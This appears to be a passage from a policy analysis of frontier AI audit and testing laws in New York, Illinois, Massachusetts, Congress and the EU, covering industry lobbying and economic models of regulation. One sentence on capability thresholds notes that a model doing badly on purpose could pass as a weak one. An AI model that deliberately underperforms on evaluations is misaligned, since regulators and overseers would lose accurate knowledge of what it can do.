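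New York's RAISE Act required an audit when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, on condition that legislators amend it the next year. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments removed the audit and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, making the law similar to California's. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss of the audit to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. Because the same amendments removed the audit and the ban and reduced the fine, it is hard to tell which of the three the industry opposed most.

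The loudest opponents of New York's RAISE Act may have been groups representing investors and small companies, rather than the large AI companies with the most to lose. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Alex Bores, the assembly member who wrote the act, said he had sent early drafts to the leading AI companies and some had replied in detail. He said Californian venture capital groups declined to suggest changes, then spent money to kill the bill. This is the sponsor's account, but it fits the position of AIN, which speaks for small companies and campaigned against a law aimed at the largest.

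Illinois then became the first state to require an audit. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, an outside auditor must report each year on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

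In Illinois, unlike in New York, two of the largest developers wanted the bill to pass. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for it, and the state Senate approved it by 52 votes to 5, Shaw Local reported. But legislators also had more reason to worry by then. A witness from Secure AI, a nonprofit that favours regulation, told them that three leading developers had found their own models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. With one success to study, we can't separate the effect of the companies' support from the effect of these reported findings.

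The Massachusetts Senate's first draft of a large economic development bill would only have set up a commission to consider outside auditors, according to the Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*. The version that passed after two days of debate would require outsiders to assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or does $1 billion of damage, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to stop a developer's work.

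The governor had not asked for this, and the state House had not agreed to it. NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026) reported in mid-November that the bill was still with a committee of six negotiators, who have until January 5, 2027 to reach a compromise and win approval for it in both chambers. Neither chamber held a recorded vote in the last full week of November, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026).

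### The case against the Illinois audit

NetChoice (2026) told an Illinois House committee that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards". It pointed out that nobody certifies AI safety auditors and no professional body has written standards for their work. It also asked how an auditor could judge whether a catastrophic risk was "unreasonable", and whether a 0.1% chance would count.

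NetChoice is right that frontier AI has no "generally accepted auditing standards", which the law requires auditors to follow. But a few organisations, including METR, already do this kind of work, and the audit is less ambitious than the objection implies. As the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied, the auditor checks whether a developer kept to its own published framework, and doesn't have to settle how dangerous the model is. For example, an auditor can check whether a company ran a test it had promised to run before each release. The center also expects the law to create demand for auditors before 2028. Its more worrying point is that some developers promise so little that there is nothing to check, as when a company writes that it "may" ask for outside advice.

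Before the Senate vote, legislators specified who could act as an auditor, added protection for trade secrets, and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. NetChoice wrote its letter after these changes and still asked the committee to remove the audit, or at least to study its feasibility first. This is some evidence that uncertainty doesn't fully explain the opposition, since clearer rules and more time should have won over some critics if uncertainty were the main problem. The evidence is weak, however, because the amendments did not supply the missing standards.

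NetChoice also warned of "additional cost burdens that competitors in jurisdictions with clearer standards do not face", and predicted that AI development would leave Illinois. The bill's sponsors had Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, none of which has its headquarters there. The objection would be serious for a rule based on where companies work. A rule based on where a model's customers are is more like the braking standard, because a developer can't avoid it by moving. The rivals that would avoid the costs are developers below the thresholds and, perhaps, foreign developers whose models anyone can download. NetChoice did not mention the foreign developers.

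AIN's executive director, Jeremy Kudon, called the audit an "expensive requirement" for startups that have few lawyers or none. Startups with revenue below $500 million are exempt. By the estimates given earlier, the cheapest kind of audit would cost a company just above that threshold roughly 0.1% of its revenue.

Kudon had two answers to this, according to Shaw Local. The first was that small companies that adapt a large model can meet the law's definition of a frontier developer. That is a reasonable worry about some parts of the law, such as the duty to report safety incidents, but the audit applies only above the revenue threshold. The second was that AI companies are growing so fast that $500 million "is actually not that much money". This argument is better, though surprising from a startup group because it concerns companies that have already succeeded. Investors who hope to own the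 next frontier developer have reason to care about the rules it would face, even if none of their companies has to pay for an audit today.

TechNet objected that, without national standards, private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations." Carmakers similarly complained that they couldn't be sure which designs would pass, but AI developers have less at stake. A developer whose auditor finds a violation has to publish the finding and may face a fine, but it can keep selling the model.

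### Why OpenAI backed Illinois but not Massachusetts

Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. OpenAI argued that the Massachusetts evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks legislators fear. Fowler also said that inconsistent state rules create confusion without making anyone safer.

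OpenAI can't be worried about the price of the evaluations. Three a year at $1 million each would cost the $50 billion developer in the earlier example less than 0.01% of its revenue. Delaying a major release by a week would cost that developer about sixteen times as much in lost revenue as the three evaluations combined.

Whether the proposal would cause a delay is less clear. As Ryan describes it, the evaluations run on a fixed schedule and the state can't block a release, so a developer could launch a model between two evaluations. But a company might hesitate to do that if evaluators were about to publish a report calling the model dangerous. Fowler's comparison is partly right, because a thorough evaluation can take three months, and if one is due every four months, evaluators would be present most of the time. A developer that disliked having outsiders look through its systems would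 have a reason to object even if the evaluations never delayed a release.

The complaint about inconsistency is weaker for now. Massachusetts's yearly audit would be similar to Illinois's, so the same auditors could probably do most of the work for both. No other state requires a risk evaluation, so the Massachusetts one would not conflict with another state's. Inconsistency would become a problem if several states each required their own evaluation, especially one after another.

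So OpenAI may be thinking ahead to a national rule. NEPM's *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (2026) reported that the company is pursuing what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching, fairly limited laws that Congress can later turn into a national rule. Under this plan, supporting Illinois helps set the pattern for other states, while Massachusetts could disrupt it. AIN had made the same complaint about Illinois two months earlier, when Kudon said the audit departed from a framework that California and New York already shared. People can evidently use a call for uniform rules to support or oppose the same audit, depending on which law they take as the model.

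Google also opposed the Massachusetts proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" and lobbied for stronger AI rules the week the Senate debated the bill. Anthropic argues that states should set stricter rules while there is no federal standard. According to NEPM, OpenAI says Anthropic wants a heavily regulated patchwork to push out competitors. Local business groups also warned that strict rules could discourage technology companies. A poll found that about three quarters of the state's voters supported the safety proposals.

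### Proposals in Congress

Congress could settle the argument over inconsistent rules by passing a national law, but it had not done so by early December 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on what such a law should contain or whether it should preempt state laws.

| Proposal | Outside check | Effect on state laws | Latest |
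|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Independent audits and continuing safety assessments; the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model in an emergency | At first barred new state duties on audits; a rewrite would keep stricter state laws | Outline of the rewrite released on November 19 |
| Senate negotiations | Testing, with a dispute over who would run it; power to block unsafe models | Would override state AI laws | Stalled in late September with no published text |
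| Anthropic's draft bill | Regular reviews by registered evaluators; a judge could halt a model | Would override some state laws, including on outside evaluation | Shared privately with members of Congress; Anthropic plans changes |
| SAFE AI Act (Senator Mark Warner) | Testing and verification led by a federal standards agency | Not specified in the summary | Proposed in July as part of a wider framework |
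| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause on advanced AI until a federal safety agency exists | Not specified in the summary | Introduced in both chambers in September |
| Accord with President Trump | Internal and external auditors, voluntarily | None | Signed in September |

The FRONTIER Act's treatment of state laws has changed the most. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft in June that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill the sponsors introduced in July would have stopped states from adding new duties on audits, risk disclosure and incident reporting. Trahan's rewrite would make the federal rule a minimum, according to Broadband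 Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so a stricter Massachusetts law would still apply.

Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version also adds audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. Democrats won both chambers in November, so Trahan has less need for Republican votes in the House, but a bill could still fail in the Senate or be vetoed. Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the outcome uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

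CCIA estimated that federal preemption of state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which assumes that companies would adopt AI faster, so hardly any of the total is money that developers would save on compliance. The estimate also covers all state AI laws, more than a hundred of which passed in 2025, so it can't be used to work out the cost of a testing rule.

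The Senate talks involved John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let them challenge a blocked release in court. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by the end of September it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

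Anthropic's own draft bill surprised some of its allies. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to stop the model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. No other agency could suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was much harsher in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argued that a company shouldn't open negotiations by offering to give up state laws for a federal standard that isn't very strong.

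Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal policy work, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted and that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He said Anthropic would make it clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators. Still, Anthropic had supported risk evaluations in Massachusetts in July, and by October it was circulating a bill that would have overridden some state rules on outside evaluation. This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's allegation that Anthropic plans to overwhelm competitors with state rules, but it would be consistent with Anthropic wanting one strict national rule and being prepared to bargain for it.

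### The capture charge

The best-known critic of Anthropic's position is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology. In October 2025 he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging startups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack perplexing. He said Anthropic would prefer a federal standard and had backed California's law only because Congress was slow. He also said that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit everyone.

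On startups, Clark has the stronger argument, at least about audits, because the Illinois audit requirement exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. Anthropic's framework would cover developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The spending test would cover a newcomer that spends heavily but has no revenue, which the Illinois requirement would exempt. That could help incumbents, but it also has a safety rationale, since a model can be dangerous before it earns anything.

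Sacks made a broader argument in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. In a post quoted by Townhall (2026), Sacks told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, since they have a duopoly on the most advanced AI and don't need anyone's permission. He argued that this would be in their own interest, because a damaging cyberattack by one of their models could expose them to enormous product liability claims, and customers already avoid unpredictable models. Sacks believes they really want suspended antitrust law, an approval process that replaces product liability, and friendly evaluators who would police competitors "who aren't even at the frontier".

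Slowing down alone is harder than Sacks suggests. In the earlier two-firm model, a firm lost twice as much profit when it alone paid a cost as when both did. If Anthropic waited and OpenAI didn't, Anthropic would lose customers, and antitrust law is meant to prevent the kind of private agreement that would have them wait together. The duopoly is also doubtful, since Stan notes that Reuters named Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as the American companies with the most advanced models.

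The drafts mostly contradict the point about product liability. Cimino said that Anthropic's proposal preserves state common law on liability, so an injured person could still sue. The amended Illinois bill specifies that it creates no new civil liability, but that provision does not remove existing liability. A clean audit might still help a company in court as evidence that it had been careful.

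Sacks's claim about the evaluators has better support. He wrote that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and METR's employees do work inside the company. Anthropic also funds Accenture's evaluations of its models directly for now, and its draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. A competitor would therefore have good reason to object if a law gave the same people a say over its models, though none of this shows that an evaluator has been lenient with Anthropic.

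Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) made more detailed proposals, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Amodei also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reported that Sacks called this plan regulatory capture as well.

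The wait would be the most burdensome part, because it would delay work on the next model and the delays could accumulate. It would fall on whichever company had the strongest model, which is often Anthropic, so a company that wanted to burden only its rivals would hardly choose it.

Making every AI developer wait could still raise their profits. Seade showed that in some markets, a cost that makes all firms hold back at once can have this effect, and AI developers might save a great deal by racing less. This version of the charge is more plausible than the one about startups and would explain why Altman agreed with Amodei, but it is only a possibility. Customers would also gain from the caution if the danger is real, so the rule would harm them mainly if it isn't.

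To prove capture, Sacks would also have to show that Anthropic's support changed the law, that its motive was commercial, and that the public lost by it. There is some evidence on the first point. The amendments to the Illinois bill drew on requests from Anthropic, a state agency, Secure AI and Senate Republicans. In Massachusetts, the Senate moved from a commission to compulsory evaluations in the same month that Anthropic was lobbying there. On motive, nobody has produced internal documents like the table-saw memos. No state-mandated audit has taken place yet, so it is too early to say whether the public has gained or lost.

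### Lobbying and election spending

The campaign against the RAISE Act was cheap. Transformer found that AIN had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in New York in 2025 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the act and other state bills. Those sums would not pay for many audits. New York dropped its audit requirement, though the governor's wish to match California may have mattered more than the advertisements.

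Far more money went into the 2026 congressional elections, through two networks that can spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One, Leading the Future, wants light national regulation. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $12.5 million each in 2025, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million. The other, Public First, wants stricter rules and received $1 million from Amodei. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit, on condition that the money not go to elections.

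| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 | 10 |

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported these figures before all the races had results. Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, lost his primary in June even though Public First outspent its rival there by almost two to one. But the rival's victory came with setbacks, as OpenAI employees protested and Brockman withdrew a second donation of $25 million.

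Many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats, which makes its better record less impressive. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general elections. Supporting a candidate also did not reliably secure agreement on policy. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose.

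Audit fees can't explain spending on this scale. With $54 million, Leading the Future could have bought a $1 million audit for each of ten companies every year for five years. Fear of delay could explain the spending, since the hypothetical $50 billion developer forgoes close to that sum when a major release is a week late. The many other AI policies at stake in the election could also explain it.

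The side that wanted regulation spent more, which also counts against the idea that an industry with concentrated interests will outspend the public. But that side did not have to organise millions of scattered citizens, because much of its support came from wealthy people and a company within the industry. Its opponents may also need less money. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that no AI law can pass without 60 votes in the Senate, and it is easier to find 41 senators to block a bill than 60 to pass one.

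### How well each explanation fits

| Explanation | Trade groups against Illinois | OpenAI for Illinois | OpenAI against Massachusetts | Anthropic for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the checks | Weak | Fits | Weak | Fits |
| Delay | Weak | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Liability | Partly fits | Fits | Possible | Doesn't fit |
| Exempt rivals | Weak | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| Raising rivals' costs | Possible | Possible | Doesn't fit | Possible |

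Cost is the weakest explanation for opposition, because the companies that would have to pay can easily do so and the startups that could not are exempt. This affordability helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to accept the Illinois audit.

Concern about delay is the best single explanation of OpenAI's two positions. The company accepted a yearly check of its procedures, which need not delay any model's release, and opposed frequent evaluations of the models themselves. But Anthropic sells similar products to similar customers and would face the same evaluations. Either it expects less delay, perhaps because it was already giving outside evaluators access to its systems, or it thinks the evaluations are worth the delay.

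The evidence on liability is mixed. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have let the state sue over serious harm, and supported the Illinois bill after it ruled out new civil liability. We would expect this from a company that fears lawsuits more than audits. However, the bills were two years apart, and OpenAI said it opposed SB 1047 because the bill would slow innovation and Congress should set the rules. In Massachusetts, a public report on a model's dangers could help someone suing its developer, but OpenAI did not mention this in its public objections. NetChoice did complain about penalties, though a fine of $1 million to $3 million is small for any company the Illinois law covers.

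Competition from rivals exempt from testing rules explains little of developers' positions on those rules so far. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete mainly with one another, and both state proposals treat them alike. This could change quickly if a large American developer began to lose customers to a foreign one that nobody evaluated.

Anthropic may support testing rules to raise its rivals' costs, but this seems unlikely because an evaluation costs about the same for every developer and so takes a larger share of Anthropic's revenue than of Google's. Anthropic could gain an advantage only if its models passed more easily or its evaluators worked faster. A simpler possible explanation is that Anthropic, like the DNA sellers that already screen their orders, has chosen to spend heavily on a safeguard, in its case outside evaluation, and a law would make its competitors do the same.

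Concern about precedent and a desire for control explain much of the remaining resistance. AIN's members don't have to pay for audits now but might one day, and OpenAI supported the rule it hoped other states would copy while opposing one it didn't want to spread. Altman also signed the September accord, which AP describes as relying largely on voluntary steps, including assessments by outside auditors, so OpenAI does not object to outside assessment as such. If its real concern is inconsistent state rules, it should accept compulsory risk evaluations in a federal law. If it fears delay, it should ask for a deadline for the evaluators. A company that mainly wants to keep control would oppose the evaluations even with a single national rule and a firm deadline.

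## Designing a testing rule: who is covered, who pays and how often

Legislators can often change the part of a testing rule that developers object to, but each change has a drawback, usually less safety or more public spending.

### Exempting small developers

A revenue threshold removes most of the burden on small developers. Even a $10 million testing programme would cost a company just above Illinois's $500 million threshold only 2% of its revenue, so few companies would stay small to avoid it.

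Revenue is a poor guide to danger. A company with billions from investors, or one that gives its models away, can train a very capable model before it earns $500 million. Anthropic's proposed criterion based on research spending would cover many of these companies, but not a developer that reached the same capabilities while spending little on research.

Computing power is a better guide, but any fixed threshold goes out of date. The EU's threshold of 10^25 calculations is a tenth of the Illinois figure, and it applies regardless of a company's revenue. As training methods improve, developers need fewer calculations to reach a given level of ability, so more capable models fall below the threshold each year. Regulators also depend on developers to report the figure honestly. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to check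 such claims.

A rule could instead depend on what a model can do, as the EU's Code of Practice does in part. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers that sign the Code must have outsiders evaluate each model unless it is comparable to one already shown to be safe. This spares companies well behind the leaders, whatever their size. But somebody has to test a model to know that it is comparable, and a model that does badly on purpose could be mistaken for a weak one.

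### Would a testing rule help foreign and open-weight developers?

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Critics of testing rules argue that customers will switch to untested foreign or open-weight models, so that domestic companies lose business and nobody is safer. The argument has three premises:

1. The rivals are close behind the developers that the rule covers.
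2. The rule can't reach them.
3. The cost or delay is large enough to matter.

The first premise is largely true. Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, which are only months behind the best American models. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight leading developers included three from China: DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The best objection is that the gap between released models can understate the lead, because developers also have unreleased models. Rivals may also be close partly because they learn from the leaders' products, in which case slowing the leaders would slow their rivals too.

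A testing rule can cover foreign developers that sell in the market. The EU's rules apply to any developer that offers a model there, just as the American braking standard applies to imported cars. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the EU will monitor companies including DeepSeek and OpenAI, and can cut off their access to its market. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers that give a model away can still face the heaviest duties. The law exempts open-source models from some requirements, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

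The best reply to this is that the rule may be hard to enforce. A company with no staff or property in Europe might ignore a fine, and copies of a model that people have already downloaded will keep working. The EU's powers are also new. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the first formal requests for information went out on August 29, some of them about independent outside evaluations. In late November the Commission was still asking developers questions.

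Regulators could also require cloud companies to host only tested models, much as the American DNA policy works through buyers. Most businesses would probably comply, but a criminal running a downloaded model at home would not. The rule could protect covered developers from losing many customers and still fail to keep dangerous models from the people regulators worry about most.

Whether the third premise is true depends on the rule. A yearly audit of procedures need not delay anything, and its price is too small to affect what customers pay. If a rule makes a developer with a six-month lead wait four weeks before each release, its lead in the market falls to about five months and stays there, as long as it keeps working on the next model during the wait. If the rule instead stops that work for 75 days with each new model, the middle of the range Amodei proposed, and rivals don't slow down,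 the six-month lead disappears by the third model.

The argument is therefore weak against audits and much stronger against pauses in development. Even where it holds, it may support faster tests or wider coverage rather than no rule.

### Regulating the developer or its customers

Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 partly because he thought the law's requirements should depend on how people use AI models. Such requirements would put more of the burden on companies that adapt a general model for a particular purpose, such as medical advice. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a weak rule of this kind could make products less safe.

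Their model has a developer, which builds a general AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it. The simplest version works as follows:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.
2. The companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer makes the model safer by some amount, *x*.
4. The specialist adds a further amount, *y*, or abandons the product.

Customers pay more for a safer product, and revenue equals the final level of safety, *x* + *y*. Safety work gets harder the more of it a company does, so it costs the developer *x*² and the specialist *y*². If they share the revenue equally, the developer's profit is (*x* + *y*)/2 − *x*² and the specialist's is (*x* + *y*)/2 − *y*².

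Without a rule, the developer and the specialist each earn most by adding 0.25 to safety, for a total of 0.5. Suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than it would reach without the rule. The developer can then do nothing, because the specialist has to make up the difference. The specialist does all the work and makes almost no profit, though still slightly more than if it gave up.

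| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist's product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If the companies split the revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and the lowest of these reduces safety by almost a quarter. A minimum of 0.5 or more can't backfire. Laufer and colleagues proved that, in this simple version, some weak rule backfires for any split that gives each company some of the revenue. They also solved nearly 50,000 cases of a version in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety, and found the same effect.

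The last row shows a more hopeful result. Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the extra revenue, so both do too little. A rule that binds both makes them safer and more profitable. This gives companies an innocent reason to ask for regulation, since neither could otherwise trust the other to do its share.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (October 2026), Tsoy finds no such backfiring. In this model, one developer sells several competing firms access to its AI. The firms might be travel agencies that want a chatbot. The developer first chooses how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates a fee, decides whether to do more safety training of its own, and competes for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, and safety training makes accidents rarer, though each further round helps less.

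Each firm adds to the developer's training until further training would cost more than the accidents it prevents. Suppose each firm stops at a total of 100 units, and the developer's general training is worth 20 units to each firm, so each adds 80. If an audit rule requires the developer to provide 50, each firm adds only 50 and the total doesn't change. If the rule requires 120, the firms add nothing and safety rises. A minimum for the firms' products also raises safety only if it is above 100.

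The two papers disagree because they differ on what firms do without a rule. In Laufer's model, the specialist then adds the same 0.25 whatever the developer did, so a developer that cuts its safety work loses revenue. The rule removes that penalty by requiring the specialist to make up the shortfall. Tsoy's firms would make it up anyway, so a weak rule changes nothing.

Tsoy also finds that competition usually pushes the firms to do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents can take customers from its rivals. The developer may do too little, because the fees it negotiates give it only part of the benefit. Audits and fines can increase safety but reduce profits, and a very strict rule could drive the developer out of the market. Subsidies avoid this problem, but the public pays for them.

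Both papers assume that regulators enforce the rule perfectly. They also assume that either company can supply safety and that safety pays off commercially. The second set of assumptions is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad travel advice, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. But a developer may lose no customers if its model helps someone build a weapon, and a travel agency using that model can't be expected to find or fix the problem. The case for testing the developer for such dangers is that no other company can do the work, a situation neither paper models.

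### When an update needs a new test

The cost of testing depends heavily on which updates count as new models, and the European guidelines are lenient about this. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), anything the original developer does to a model after its main training run counts as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, and its responsibility covers only its own changes.

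The developer still has to update its safety report as the risks change, even if an update counts as the same model. But further training can make a model much more capable, and a rule that identified models by name would miss this.

A lighter check for minor updates would save small developers a lot of money. The company in the earlier example had $50 million in revenue and spent $24 million a year testing twelve releases. If two of them needed the full $2 million evaluation and the other ten needed only a $100,000 check, the bill would fall to $5 million, cutting testing from 48% of revenue to 10%. A developer could avoid the full evaluation by splitting a large change into small updates, so the rule should compare each update with the last fully evaluated version instead of the previous release.

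### Deadlines and access

Large developers care more about time than about fees, so the most useful concession to them is a deadline for the testers. In the earlier example, a four-week limit would cap the lost revenue at about $190 million, but only if the developer could release the model even when the testers hadn't finished. A developer could then use up the testing time by being slow to hand over what the testers need, so the four weeks should start only once the testers have full access.

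The EU puts its deadline on the developer instead. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission sets developers a time limit for giving its evaluators access, but the articles on evaluations set no time limit for finishing an evaluation. The lack of a time limit matters less than it would under an approval system, because developers can normally release a model without waiting for the Commission. In an emergency, though, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the law.

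A short deadline also limits how much testers can do, unless they start on earlier versions of the model. If there are too few testers, even a long deadline may be impossible to meet. The Code of Practice excuses a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. This keeps a shortage of testers from blocking releases, but it gives a reluctant developer little reason to look hard.

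Developers that mainly want to keep control will find the European rules harder to accept. The Commission can demand the model's source code, its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off the logs that would show what the evaluators did. In return, outside experts must keep business secrets confidential, and developers can challenge an expert's independence. Developers would resist less if evaluators could only put questions to the model, but Goyal and colleagues found that seeing a model's inner workings can be decisive for catching a developer that cheats.

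### Who pays the testers

Having each developer hire its own tester is simplest, but a tester that depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. Rules differ in how strictly they guard against this. California lets an approved auditor charge market rates to the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial dependence on the developer. When the Commission appoints experts, it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers in at least the previous twelve months. Accenture's work for Anthropic would count against its appointment. Applied strictly, this test could exclude many of the most experienced people.

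Public testers avoid the conflict of interest but may have too little capacity. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If a thorough evaluation took six people three months, the whole unit could complete at most 24 a year, but ten developers with monthly releases would need 120. Public testers also depend on yearly budgets, so legislators could defeat a testing law by underfunding it, as Roosevelt worried they could with meat inspection.

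A third option is to charge developers in proportion to their revenue and have a public agency choose the testers. Suppose one developer earns $50 billion a year and another earns $50 million, and each releases two models a year that cost $2 million apiece to test. If each developer pays for its own tests, each owes $4 million. If they split the $8 million total in proportion to revenue, the small developer pays about $8,000 and the large one pays the rest, which is less than 0.02% of its revenue.

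Funding tests through a levy on developers' sales turns a fixed compliance cost into one that grows with sales, which removes most of the disadvantage of being small. Large developers could fairly object that they were paying to test their competitors' models. Small developers would also have little reason to limit how many models they submitted, so the agency might have to charge a modest fee for each.

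### Who counts as an auditor

NetChoice objected to the Illinois audit because nobody certifies AI safety auditors. On September 9, 2026, California enacted two laws that begin to address this. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations", and requires it to consider their technical skill, methods and conflicts of interest (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. From January 2029, only auditors on it may sell or conduct audits needed to comply with California's AI laws (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

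Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. They also come too late to settle matters in Illinois, where audits begin in 2028.

Accreditation takes money as well as time. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 20 auditors had to cover $5 million through registration fees, each would pay $250,000 a year, nearly the price of the cheapest audit. The fee would be far lower if hundreds of auditors of other AI systems also registered. High fees or demanding entry requirements would protect established auditors from competition, much as a fixed testing cost can protect established developers.

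BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 as premature. It argued that official approval could favour particular methods before anyone knows which work best, and that the law sets no minimum experience for auditors. Both concerns are reasonable, but they conflict, because a stricter entry test for auditors would favour particular methods even more.

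BSA's other main worry was liability. Under SB 813, a court deciding whether an AI system caused harm may consider that the system was audited, though the audit doesn't settle the case. BSA feared that companies would feel obliged to buy audits to protect themselves, and wanted a provision that lacking one can't by itself establish negligence.

Legislators could win support for a testing rule by giving developers that pass a demanding audit some protection in court. But injured people would then find it harder to sue, and developers would look for the most lenient auditor who could give them that protection. Letting courts consider both the result and the quality of the audit would be safer, but it would give developers less certainty.

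### One test for several governments

Taking several states' tests one after another was the most expensive case in the earlier example, so large developers have good reason to avoid it. Congress could prevent this by overriding state laws with a national rule, but if that rule turned out to be weak, no state could strengthen it. A national minimum would let states go further, but developers would get less of the uniformity they want.

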